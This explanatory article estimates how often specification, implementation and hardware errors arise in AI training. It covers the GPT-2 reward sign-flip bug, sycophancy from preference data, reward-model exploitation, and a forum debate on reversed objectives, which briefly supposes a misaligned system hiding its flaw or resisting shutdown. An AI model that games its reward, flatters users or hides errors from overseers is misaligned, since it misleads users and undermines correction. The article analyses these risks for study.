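# How likely are specification and implementation errors in advanced AI development?

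## What counts as an error, and what would its base rate measure?

Developers of modern AI systems choose an objective, usually a score, and a training process adjusts the system until it scores well, so they do not write out its behaviour line by line. A specification error occurs when the objective, as the developers wrote it down, labelled it or scored it, differs from what they want. An implementation error occurs when the code, data pipeline or configuration does not do what the developers specified. A hardware fault is a physical failure in the machine, which can make a correct program compute or store a wrong value.

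Specification and implementation errors are routine in software, and most do little harm. Writers on AI safety care about them because a very capable system could pursue a wrong objective competently. In the worst case, an error would reverse the system's objective, and the outcome might be bad enough that even a one-in-a-million chance would deserve attention. Estimating that chance requires a count of errors and a number to divide it by, and there are several ways to choose each.

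### How a model gets its objective

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The resulting model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so they train it further, partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply, a procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward replies more likely.

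A short program can check the answer to a sum or a programming exercise and issue the reward, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises a polite reply. Developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback instead, which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between replies and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they run reinforcement learning using the reward model's scores as rewards.

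An early version shows the moving parts. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, and asked paid labellers to pick the best of four texts. From the choices they built a reward model r, where r(x, y) is the score for reply y to prompt x. Training then maximised a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

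Here π is the model in training, ρ is the original model, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training answers x with y, and β sets the strength of the second term, the KL penalty. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty on a reply is zero if training has not changed its probability, and β times log 10, or about 2.3β, if training has made it ten times as likely.

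The KL penalty is used because the reward model only approximates human judgement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters as possible results. According to him, most training of this kind still used a KL penalty as of 2026. Researchers also monitor the KL value, since a very large one can indicate a bug.

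### One model, three errors

Suppose a company trains a model in this way to write polite replies to customers.

A company's raters see pairs of replies and pick the more polite one. In one pair, the replies are to a customer who has sent in a form with a mistake in it. One reply thanks her and points out the mistake, and the other tells her the form is perfect. The raters, working fast, tend to prefer the second. The reward model learns this preference from the data, and the company ends up with a model that flatters customers, even though all the code works. This is a specification error because the company wanted the model to be courteous but rewarded it for being pleasant.

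Something close to this happened in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model produced extreme flattery. Lambert cites a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet and received enthusiastic agreement. He notes that preference data can reinforce flattery when it gives too much weight to support and too little to accuracy. In a milder case, Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccurate and redundant summaries but did not mention copying. Their models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on forum posts and 98% on news articles, and the labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones.

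Now suppose the raters choose well, but a programmer reverses one comparison in the script that loads their choices, so that every preferred reply enters the training data as the rejected one. The reward model learns to score rudeness highly, and the company ends up with a model that writes insults, which the KL penalty keeps fluent. This is an implementation error, because the specification was correct. Ziegler and colleagues had a similar error when a bug in their code flipped the sign of the reward.

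In the third version, the raters and the programmer do their jobs, but a stray particle of radiation flips a bit in memory, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The effect depends partly on which bit flips. In a common 32-bit number format, flipping the sign bit turns 3.0 into −3.0, while flipping the last bit turns it into roughly 3.0000002. The effect also depends on how long the number stays in use. An error in a score that the algorithm uses once and discards spoils one small step among a great many, but a damaged weight in the reward model can affect every later score until someone reloads a clean copy.

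Real cases are harder to sort because both kinds of error can produce the same configuration file. If an engineer sets β to zero, that is a specification error if she wrongly thought the penalty was unnecessary, and an implementation error if she meant to type 0.1.

Disagreement between human labellers also makes specification errors hard to count. When the researchers on the GPT-2 project labelled the same four-way comparisons, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labellers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Each disagreement shifts the objective a little, but nobody would log every one as an error, so anyone counting specification errors has to decide when a disagreement qualifies.

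### From fault to failure

Engineers who study dependable computing have worked on a vocabulary for faults, errors and failures since the 1980s. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a widely used statement of that vocabulary, defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. A fault is dormant until some input or condition activates it and produces an error. The error may then spread between components, but the system fails only if the error affects the service it delivers.

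In these terms, the programmer's reversed comparison is a fault that stays dormant until someone runs the script. The swapped labels and the bad weights that the reward model learns from them are errors. The rude reply on a customer's screen is the failure. Rating instructions that don't rule out flattery also contain a fault. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, an earlier report by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, traces a specifier's slip through the same stages. The specifier omits a function, which leaves a gap in the written specification, and the system fails when a user needs that function.

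In their 2004 definitions, Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is for, not against its written specification. This matters for AI because a system can comply fully with its specification and still fail. People may recognise the failure only from its consequences, so any tally of specification errors will miss those that have not yet caused harm.

Two published "error rates" may count quite different events, because engineers don't all define "error" the same way. Some reserve the word for a bad internal state of the system and use "fault" for what most people call a specification or implementation error. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) follows this usage and lists a mistake in specification, design or implementation among its examples of a fault. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) instead uses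 the definitions in the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, where an error can be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of that error in the software.

Faults, activations and failures each have their own rate, and the rates have different units. Faults are counted per thousand lines of code, and failures per reply or per hour of use. The activation rate depends on how often the faulty code runs and on what inputs. The numbers can also grow or shrink from one stage to the next. One reversed comparison can corrupt all of 60,000 labels, while a hundred faults in a module that nobody runs corrupt none.

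Published mathematics can also contain a dormant error. The reward model's loss formula, as printed in Ziegler and colleagues' paper, lacks a minus sign. Minimising it as written would train the reward model to give the lowest scores to the options labellers preferred. The models in the paper mostly learned in the right direction, so this particular error was apparently not in the code used to train them.

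Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why many errors don't lead to failure. Redundancy in the system, deliberate or accidental, may compensate for the bad value, or the system may never use the value or may overwrite it first. Training offers some similar protection because averaging over many examples dilutes a single wrong score. Averaging doesn't dilute a systematic mistake, which biases every example in the same direction. Avižienis and colleagues also observe that most development faults left in large, complex software are elusive, meaning that the conditions that activate them are rare and hard to reproduce, so the faults that testers find are a poor sample of those that remain.

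### A count divided by an exposure

A base rate is the number of times an event occurred divided by the exposure, the number of opportunities for it to occur. *Human Error Probability Estimation Using Licensee Event Reports* (Voska and O'Brien, 1984) applies this to nuclear power plants, dividing the number of human errors of a particular type by the number of opportunities for that type of error. The rate describes the past, and is a fair estimate of the probability of an error at the next opportunity only if the records are sound and conditions stay similar.

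Two earlier analyses in their field did not divide errors by the number of chances to make them. One group read more than 11,800 summaries of incident reports from American plants and identified about 1,100 human errors, or human error in 9% of the reports. That figure doesn't measure how often an operator sets a valve wrongly, because it leaves out the valves that operators set correctly. Another group divided operator errors by hours of operation. Voska and O'Brien considered the result of limited use, since risk assessment needs the chance that a specific action goes wrong. The error count also had problems, with one report attributing a pump's failure to a mechanical cause when the operators had not lined up its valves correctly.

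A software error rate could plausibly be measured against any of several exposures. In one year, a hypothetical developer maintains 400,000 lines of training code, completes 200 training runs and releases four models. An audit finds 12 implementation errors that altered the reward.

| Unit of exposure | Calculation | Errors per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Thousand lines of code | 12 ÷ 400 | 0.03 |
| Training run | 12 ÷ 200 | 0.06 |
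| Released model | 12 ÷ 4 | 3 |

The last figure cannot be a probability, since it exceeds one. It also does not mean that each released model contains three errors, because the developer may have fixed eleven of the twelve before any release. The middle figure is not quite the chance that a run goes wrong. If all 12 errors occurred in five runs, 2.5% of runs went wrong. If a single bug was in the code for 40 runs, at least 20% did.

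The choice of divisor also changes the forecast. Suppose the developer makes 1,000 runs next year on a code base of the same size. The rate per run gives a forecast of 60 errors, and the rate per line gives 12. Which forecast is closer depends on how the errors arise. A reversed comparison stays in the code, and further runs repeat its effects without creating new mistakes, so lines of code (or, better, changes to the code) are a sensible divisor for such errors. Radiation strikes accumulate with the number of devices and the hours they run. Specification errors probably increase with the number of objectives or sets of rating instructions that people write.

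A probability of "one in a million" is similarly meaningless without a unit. If a fault has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring per device-hour, a 1,000-hour training run on 10,000 processors should have about ten such faults.

### Three questions about frequency

"How likely are errors?" could mean how often any error occurs, how often one reaches a released system, or how often one causes a catastrophe. A writer can switch from one of these meanings to another without anyone noticing. The bug in the GPT-2 experiment bears on how often errors occur, and the researchers noticed it once training had finished. The flattery in GPT-4o reached a released system, but neither error caused a catastrophe.

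The quantities do connect:

catastrophes per released model = errors per released model × share of errors that survive to release × share of survivors that cause a catastrophe

If one of the invented developer's twelve errors survived, the first two terms give 3 × 1/12, or 0.25 surviving errors per released model. The audit doesn't measure the third term, the chance that a surviving error causes a catastrophe. If that chance is one in a thousand, the product is one in 4,000 per released model, and if it is one in a billion, the product is one in 4 billion. This range comes from the third term, so a better bug count would barely narrow it.

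The share of errors that survives to release also varies by type of error. Testers at the polite-reply company would probably notice fluent insults quickly, but they might mistake flattery for good manners. An average over all errors would therefore give the wrong survival rate for both.

"Catastrophe" also needs a definition. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when the cost of the harm is orders of magnitude higher than the benefit of correct service, a far lower threshold than human extinction. Their earlier report treats safety as reliability with respect to catastrophic failures alone. On that definition, a chatbot that gives a wrong answer every hour can be safe despite being unreliable. A system can also run for a thousand hours without failing and still be unsafe because it contains a dormant fault.

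## Where did the worry about a reversed objective come from?

AI safety writers were discussing reversed objectives before anyone had published a real example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the main argument in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI reported a bug that had led them to train a language model to write the kind of text its raters liked least. The next year, users of the forum LessWrong tried to estimate the chance that a similar bug in a far more capable system would cause a catastrophe.

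### One minus sign away

Yudkowsky begins with a thought experiment in which developers can build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work, and can give it an exact description of what humans value. This description, V, assigns a number to each possible future, with higher numbers for better futures. A system that maximises V would look for the best future it could reach, but if it maximised −V instead, it would look just as skilfully for the worst.

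He calls the second kind of outcome hyperexistential, meaning worse than an AGI that quickly kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips (the field's stock example of a pointless goal). He claims that the two systems are close in design space, meaning that a small change to one design would produce the other. They differ only in a sign and share nearly everything that makes the first system hard to build, including its knowledge of the world, its ability to plan and V itself.

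A design isn't dangerous just because it is close to a harmful one. As Yudkowsky points out, a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very close to one that gets −34, and people cope by preventing the errors that would turn one into the other. He thinks developers can do little better than that about ordinary extinction risks, because any AGI powerful enough to be useful is close to a great many designs that would kill everyone.

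Far fewer objectives would lead to a hyperexistential outcome, meaning a fate worse than death, than to extinction. Most simple objectives would lead a powerful system to rearrange the world for some purpose of no interest to humans, which would kill people but not subject them to anything worse. To bring about a fate worse than death, a system has to be able to distinguish it from other possible futures. A system that contains V can do this, because whatever identifies the best outcomes also identifies the worst. Yudkowsky therefore recommends that early AGIs contain no description of such fates, so that reversing a sign would not direct the system toward one.

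Yudkowsky describes the path from V to −V as a "simple negative miracle" that would still require bad luck, but he thinks even very small probabilities are worth reducing when the outcome is this bad. A cosmic ray could flip the sign of the system's objective, for example, though he adds that only an otherwise poor design would let a single-bit error have such vast effects. A programmer who typed a minus sign in the wrong place would cause the same reversal. He also mentions that, even without an error, someone who wanted to extort the system could threaten to bring about whatever V ranks lowest.

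This worry assumes that a system's objective sits in one place, separate from its abilities, so that changing the objective leaves the abilities intact. Language models don't obviously fit that picture. Their reward is outside the model and shapes it over many updates. Reversing the reward might therefore produce a broken model rather than a capable one with the opposite objective.

### The GPT-2 bug

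In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a happy tone. They also told raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful. A reward model that predicted the raters' choices well would give explicit text a very low score.

Someone then refactored the code (reorganised it without intending to change what it does) and introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, the term that keeps the model close to ordinary language. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The text's coherence surprised the researchers, who said a flipped reward would usually produce gibberish.

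The second flip explains the difference. Write K for the logarithm in the KL penalty, log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]. The intended reward is then

R = r − βK

Reversing the whole expression gives

−R = −r + βK

and the penalty has become a bonus. The model now earns reward for text that the original model found improbable, and the most improbable text is nonsense. If the same bug reverses the penalty once more, the result is

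−r − βK

The penalty has its original sign because it was flipped twice, but the reward model's score r was flipped only once. Training therefore still pushes the model towards natural language, but of the kind that raters like least.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose β is 0.5 and the original model writes a certain cheerful continuation half the time, an explicit one 1% of the time and a gibberish one once in a billion times. The table gives the reward for each continuation if the trained model always writes it, so that K = log (1/ρ). In each of the last three columns, training favours the continuation with the highest number.

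| Continuation | r | K | Intended: r − βK | Whole reward reversed: −r + βK | Penalty reversed again: −r − βK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 3 | 0.7 | 2.7 | −2.7 | −3.3 |
| Explicit | −3 | 4.6 | −5.3 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 20.7 | −10.4 | 10.4 | −10.4 |

Leaving out the penalty, rather than reversing it, is also enough to produce gibberish. In a separate test, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty to score highly on an automatic classifier of positive sentiment. The model learned to answer different passages with the same meaningless string, which ended by repeating the word "easily". The classifier rated this kind of output 99.97% likely to be positive.

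The researchers did not publish the faulty lines of code. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, an animated video script by the pseudonymous writers Jai and Writer, offers a plausible reconstruction but stresses that OpenAI has never given the exact details. In this version, a programmer deletes one minus sign, which inverts a variable that the code uses in both the penalty and the combined reward.

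One sign flip in a different place would have had the same effect as these two, so this kind of accident doesn't require a rare coincidence. If a bug reverses r alone, before the code subtracts the penalty, the result is again −r − βK. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies, as the programmer did in the earlier example, would also produce this result. Whether a sign error leads to nonsense or fluent bad behaviour therefore depends on where in the calculation it occurs.

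The model trained overnight while the researchers were asleep, and they noticed the problem only once training had finished. A standard run in these experiments covered two million continuations. The researchers suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the assembly line can pull to stop production, so that any rater could halt a training run. In the experiments that collected ratings during training, raters typically returned a sample's rating in about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), so raters on such a run could have raised an alarm long before morning if they had had a way to.

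Without that means, the raters' diligence could make things worse. Jai and Writer describe a loop in which raters marked the text down more harshly as it became more explicit. This taught the reward model more precisely what they disliked, and because the sign was reversed, the language model was rewarded for producing it.

### How well the bug fits the argument

The GPT-2 case supports Yudkowsky's argument on two points. The reversed model stayed fluent, so a sign error can change a system's goal without destroying its competence. The case also fits his fear that a description of bad outcomes could become the goal after a reversal. The researchers wrote the rule about explicit content to keep such text out, but after the reversal the model produced the kind of text the rule described.

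The model still wrote competently because GPT-2 had learned to write before any reward model existed, and the KL penalty preserved that skill. Language models trained in this order are therefore somewhat closer to Yudkowsky's picture, in which abilities and objective are separate, than a system that learns everything from its reward.

The case gives much less support to his view of how severe the outcome would be. The researchers called the result "maximally bad output", but it was bad only by the standard of a reward model trained on a few thousand judgements about cheerful prose. Reversing that model didn't produce anything like −V, because the model was nothing like V. An inaccurate objective has a fairly harmless opposite, so specification errors offer some accidental protection against sign errors. This protection weakens as developers get better at describing what people want.

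Estimating a frequency from the case is even harder, because it is a single event and nobody has published the number of comparable training runs. People probably fix sign errors that produce gibberish without writing them up, so the published record overrepresents errors with stranger results.

### Two estimates from 2020

In 2020 a LessWrong user, Anirandis, asked about the "likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug". Anirandis had thought the worst outcomes from AGI were extremely improbable, but questioned this because the GPT-2 bug looked like exactly the kind of error that could cause one.

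One sceptic in the discussion considered a system that starts out knowing nothing and that developers then train on the negative of the objective they intended. The sceptic put the chance that such a system kills everyone before anybody notices a problem at under one in a million. The most likely result was that the system would fail to learn at all, which the sceptic had seen happen many times after making the same mistake. If it did learn something harmful, people would turn it off before it could learn to stop them. Deceiving its developers would also take skills that need time to train.

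The sceptic explained that they chose this figure, rather than a lower one, partly because very small probabilities are strange to handle. They would have given about the same odds to a mugger's claim to be God, and would not have paid the mugger.

Another participant was more worried. This person had no definite estimate beforehand but, thinking back, suggested about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten. The argument that people would notice the problem and switch the system off lowered that estimate tenfold, to about 1 in 30,000. That argument could still fail if an important system learned faster than expected, if the people in charge were grossly negligent, or if training skipped the stage at which a system is misaligned but still too stupid to be dangerous. An unlucky coincidence might also keep anyone from noticing or correcting the problem.

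The two figures, about thirty times apart, describe different events. The sceptic's is the chance of extinction if the objective has already been reversed. The worried participant's apparently covers the whole chain, from the bug occurring to a catastrophe of the kind Anirandis had asked about. Comparing them requires the chance that the bug occurs, which neither gave. If it were one in ten, the sceptic's figure would imply less than one in ten million for the whole chain, more than 300 times lower than the worried participant's 1 in 30,000.

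They may also have been picturing different machines. The sceptic accepted that a sign error could be dangerous in a system that already knew a great deal about the world and then received its goal as code, which it interpreted literally. But the sceptic seriously doubted that developers would build AGI that way. If they did, the larger problem would be writing down the right goal at all, and a flipped sign would be one way of getting it wrong.

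This is probably the most important disagreement, because even a small chance of the other design can add more risk than the blank slate does. Suppose someone accepts the sceptic's one in a million for blank slates but gives the other design a 1% chance, and thinks that a reversed objective there would have a 1 in 300 chance of killing everyone. The second design alone then contributes a risk of 1 in 30,000, more than thirty times the most that the blank slate could add. A system that learns first from text and then from reward fits neither design, because it doesn't read its goal literally from a line of code and is no longer a blank slate when the reward arrives. The sceptic has seen reversed systems learn nothing, but that is weaker evidence about this kind of system, and GPT-2 is a counterexample.

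The sceptic thought it was a mistake to act on a one-in-a-million chance if someone had chosen that number only because smaller ones felt uncomfortable. The worried participant replied that such a bug had already happened at least once, in an important system at a major AI company, and that greater care in future would make another only about ten times less likely. The sceptic didn't dispute that it would happen again, but doubted that it would have a large effect on the world. The worried participant agreed that people would probably catch it in time.

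By the end, they broadly agreed that sign errors would recur. They still disagreed about how likely one was to go uncorrected and do great harm, and the GPT-2 bug is poor evidence on that question for either side. The sceptic said OpenAI had switched the faulty system off, but the run had finished before anyone looked. The delay did no damage because the model could only write text for researchers.

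Another participant doubted that such a simple mistake could lead to the worst outcome. To do the worst thing possible, a reversed system would need a correct description of human values and the ability to act on it, so nearly everything except the sign would have to be right. A system with other faults would be more likely to use people as raw material, which would cause extinction but nothing worse. This makes a hyperexistential catastrophe less likely, but it does not reduce the chance of a lethal one.

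Anirandis came to accept that a reversed objective would be hard to miss during training. Anirandis wrote that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was probably right that the error could plausibly get through only if the system was already smart enough to think about concealing it. Anirandis then turned to errors after release. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had given an example in which a programmer reverses the meaning of a true-or-false setting in a database but does not update all the programs that read it. A system that is still learning while in use then begins to drive down the quantity it was meant to raise. Anirandis found this more worrying than the cosmic rays people usually brought up.

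## How often do hardware faults corrupt AI systems, and could one reverse an objective?

Records from large data centres suggest that worn or badly made chips are a much more common source of wrong values than cosmic rays flipping bits. Most of these wrong values have little effect on a model, and most of the rest do damage that looks nothing like a reversed goal. A hardware fault could plausibly reverse an objective only by corrupting one of the few stored values that set the direction of training.

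### How a particle flips a bit

Computer memory holds each bit as a small electric charge or the state of a tiny circuit. Cosmic rays strike atoms in the upper atmosphere and produce showers of particles, including neutrons, some of which reach the ground. A neutron has no charge and passes through most materials, but occasionally one hits the nucleus of a silicon atom in a chip. The collision throws off charged fragments, which knock electrons loose along their path. If enough of the freed charge collects in one memory cell, the bit flips. Alpha particles, which come mainly from traces of radioactive material in the chip's packaging, are charged and knock electrons loose directly. Engineers call the result a soft error because the cell is undamaged and works normally once the computer writes a new value to it.

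Engineers measure the rate of hardware faults in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. A chip rated at 100 FIT would fail about once in 1,100 years, but a data centre with 10,000 of them would have a failure roughly every 1,000 hours. For memory, the rate is usually given per megabit (Mb), because a larger memory has more cells that can fail.

Radiation-induced memory error rates vary so much with conditions that a single figure means little. Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, criticised a claim that background radiation flips one bit in four gigabytes of memory every 33 hours, or roughly 900 FIT per megabit, as highly misleading without the altitude, latitude, surroundings and source of the evidence. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, reports that memory in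 aircraft could have suffered around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025. That is about 8,000 times the rate in the claim.

Ladkin also doubted the neutron explanation. Around 2000 he traced the evidence for it in aircraft electronics to one laboratory experiment, which his particle-physicist colleagues found unconvincing. Manufacturers have since made neutron-beam tests routine, so the explanation is now better supported, but his point about conditions still holds.

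### How computers catch flips

The simplest protection is parity, in which the hardware adds one bit to each group of bits to make the total number of 1s even. A single flip makes the total odd, which reveals an error but not its position. Two flips make the total even again, so they go undetected.

Error-correcting memory, or ECC, adds several check bits, each covering a different selection of the data. The pattern of failed checks identifies the flipped bit, so the hardware can flip it back. The common form corrects any single flipped bit in a word of memory and can detect two but not correct them. A stronger form, chipkill, can correct up to four adjacent bits, so the memory keeps working when a chip that supplies four bits of each word fails.

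A checksum is a short number that a program calculates from a block of data and stores alongside it. Anyone who later reads the block can recalculate the checksum and compare it with the stored one. This catches damage to files and network messages, but not a value that was already wrong when the program calculated the original checksum.

These methods protect data in storage or in transit, but AI training also requires an enormous amount of arithmetic. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a particle striking the multiplication circuits of an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for training, and flipping a bit of the sum. Neither parity nor ECC detects the error because it occurs in the circuits that calculate the sum. The processor then writes the wrong sum to protected memory, where ECC preserves it as if it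 were correct. Engineers call it silent data corruption when hardware produces a wrong value without any alarm or crash.

### Most memory errors come from broken memory

The best-known field study of memory errors is *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, which covers most of Google's servers from January 2006 to June 2008. Those machines are now long obsolete. The study reports average rates of 25,000 to about 70,000 errors per billion hours of operation per megabit, compared with 200 to 5,000 in earlier studies. In a typical year, about a third of machines and over 8% of memory modules had at least one error that the hardware could correct. About 1.3% of machines had an error that the hardware couldn't correct, and Google then shut the machine down and replaced the module.

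A fifth of the affected modules produced more than 94% of the errors, whereas radiation should scatter errors at random over the fleet. Depending on the type of machine, an affected module had a median of 42 to 167 errors a year, while the mean was 20,000 to 140,000. Error rates were also two to three times higher on busy machines than on quiet ones, even at the same temperature. Permanent damage, which causes "hard" errors, would explain both findings, since a broken cell repeatedly gives a wrong value and a busy machine reads it more often. *Cosmic Rays Don’t Strike Twice*, a later analysis of nearly 300 terabyte-years of memory use, also attributes a large fraction of errors to permanent defects.

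Memory error rates are hard to use for predicting new faults because they count repeated errors from the same fault. A computer that reads one broken cell 100,000 times records 100,000 errors. An average of 25,000 FIT (errors per billion hours of operation) per megabit therefore greatly overstates how often a healthy bit flips.

### Processors that compute wrong answers

Google and Meta both published papers in 2021 about processors that silently give wrong answers. Meta found the problem in about 1 in 1,000 machines, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on how computer systems recover from failures.

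Google's newer data give a similar figure. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about 5,000 chips per million have a manufacturing defect that the factory's tests missed, compared with the 100 to 500 the industry expects. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently. This rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of machine, and newer generations were not clearly better. These figures are lower bounds because Google's tests also miss some defective chips.

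Most of the faulty chips do real work before anyone finds them. For one type of server, tests between installation and first use found only 12% of the defective machines. Later tests found 29%, investigation of crashes and other suspicious events found 49%, and checks inside important software found the remaining 10%. When Google sent a selection of chips back for close study, the vendor couldn't reproduce any wrong behaviour in 36% of them.

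Mitra and colleagues also measured how often defective chips make mistakes. They added fine-grained checks to 1% of the running time of thousands of training jobs on machine-learning accelerators, the specialised processors that do most AI computation. The median defective accelerator produced about one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checking (916,000 per billion hours). They describe comparable rates in ordinary processors as much higher than the rates of radiation-induced errors.

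### How many errors to expect in one training run

These figures allow a rough estimate for a real training run. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 processors, and published a record of interruptions over 54 days, or 1,296 hours. The exposure is

16,384 chips × 1,296 hours ≈ 21.2 million chip-hours

If one chip in 1,000 is defective, and each defective chip produces wrong outputs at Google's median rate, the expected number is

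21.2 million × 1/1,000 × 916,000/1,000,000,000 ≈ 19 wrong outputs

The cluster would contain about 16 defective chips, each producing slightly more than one silent error in 54 days. Averaged over all chips, healthy and defective, the rate is about 916 FIT, or just under one silent error per million chip-hours. At that rate, a 100-day run on 100,000 chips would have about 220 silent errors.

The estimate could be too high, because one in 1,000 is the share of chips that prove defective over their whole lives, and an operator will have removed some of them before the run begins. But it could also be too low, because tests miss some defective chips and the median doesn't reflect the few that are far worse than the rest. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 15 faulty machines. One got nearly 3% of the values wrong in one type of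 calculation, while several got none wrong. A single machine like that first one would produce more wrong values in an instant than the estimate gives for all 54 days. The estimate also assumes that Nvidia's chips fail about as often as those in Google's fleet.

Companies have noticed silent data corruption during training at rates close to this estimate. Llama 3's training had 419 unexpected interruptions in the 54 days, about one every three hours, and Ma and colleagues report that Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption. Google estimated that such an event occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, which would be four to eight events in 54 days. Both figures are for incidents, each of which can involve a great many wrong outputs, and both leave out any corruption that nobody noticed.

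Newer records suggest that much hardware corruption goes unnoticed. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta added AMD processors to a fleet that had used only Nvidia's. Silent corruption grew with the size of the cluster and was the hardest reliability problem to control. Meta now repeats steps of the calculation and compares checksums of the results. When they differ, the system compares the machine's processors in pairs and removes the machine if one processor's results differ from all the others'. Meta also runs this check on new machines before they join the training fleet, and it catches more than twice as much silent corruption as the manufacturer's tool. An operator that relied on the manufacturer's tool would therefore have measured less than half the rate that Meta found, without knowing that it had missed the rest.

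### What a flip does to a stored number

Whether one of these errors matters depends on what it changes. A standard 32-bit number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits, which set its scale, and 23 fraction bits, which set its digits. The table shows how flipping different bits would change a weight of 0.75.

| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 255,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000 |
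| Second-highest exponent bit | about 0.00000000000000000004 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.75000006 |

A random bit flip has a 23 in 32 chance of landing in the fraction, where it usually changes the number only slightly. Flipping the highest exponent bit does the most damage. It turns any weight between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical language model, into an enormous value or one that isn't a valid number.

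A fault that flips the sign of a weight reverses only that weight, not the model's whole objective. In a language model, each output of a layer is a sum of thousands of weights, each multiplied by an input. Suppose a sum has 4,096 terms, all of size a, with random signs. Its typical size is √4,096 × a, or 64a. Reversing one weight changes the sum by 2a, about 3% of its typical size, and doesn't change the layer's thousands of other outputs.

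A trained model's behavior depends on billions of weights together, and no single weight stores its goal as a number whose sign could be flipped. Even reversing the sign of every weight would probably produce nonsense. A single huge weight can ruin a model because it overwhelms every other term in its sum, but that would not leave a capable model with the opposite goal.

Real hardware faults often do more than flip a single bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a modern GPU, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Single-bit flips were a minority, and other faults turned results into zero, infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of a meaningless calculation). The errors also followed regular patterns across neighbouring results, so the chance of many flips can't be estimated by treating each one as independent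 and multiplying small probabilities together. Even so, reversing a goal would require a coordinated change to billions of weights, which is far more than a block of damaged results.

Deliberately chosen bit flips can do far more harm than the same number of random ones, so these results are not evidence that AI systems are safe from sabotage.

### What faulty chips do to a model in training

Training repeats the same calculation so many times that small errors could, in principle, build up. Ma and colleagues tested this on 15 machines, lent by a cloud company, that had failed the company's own checks for silent corruption. Some had passed at first and failed only after use in training. The researchers trained identical models on a faulty machine and a healthy one at the same time, using software that made every healthy machine produce exactly the same results, so any difference came from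 the faulty hardware.

One experiment measured the gradient, the list of numbers that sets how far and in which direction the training algorithm adjusts each weight. Write g for the correct gradient and g′ for the one from the faulty machine. The size of the error is

‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the overall length of the list. If a fault reversed the gradient completely, g′ would equal −g and the ratio would be 2. The ratio has to exceed 1 before the faulty gradient points even partly backwards. The largest value on any of the 15 machines was 0.051, about forty times too small for a reversal.

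Another experiment let the errors accumulate. The weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from those on the healthy one, though the training loss, the measure of error that developers usually watch, stayed almost identical. On one machine the weights matched for 450 steps and then began to diverge quickly. Most of the models drifted at similar speeds, however often their hardware made mistakes. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that a hardware error mostly just nudges the model, and ordinary training then carries it towards a different solution of similar quality.

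They also fine-tuned the language model Mistral 7B to answer multiple-choice questions. Most of the models trained on faulty machines scored about as well as the one trained on a healthy machine, and they disagreed with it no more than another model trained on a healthy machine with the examples in a different order. On one set of questions, though, the training loss on a faulty machine spiked near the end, and the resulting model got every question wrong.

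The score of zero is much more likely to mean that the model no longer produced usable answers than that it deliberately chose wrong ones, since Ma and colleagues describe its weights as fully corrupted. Either failure would explain a score below random guessing, which would get some answers right. Other machines had similar spikes earlier in training and recovered, so the damage probably depended largely on when the spike occurred.

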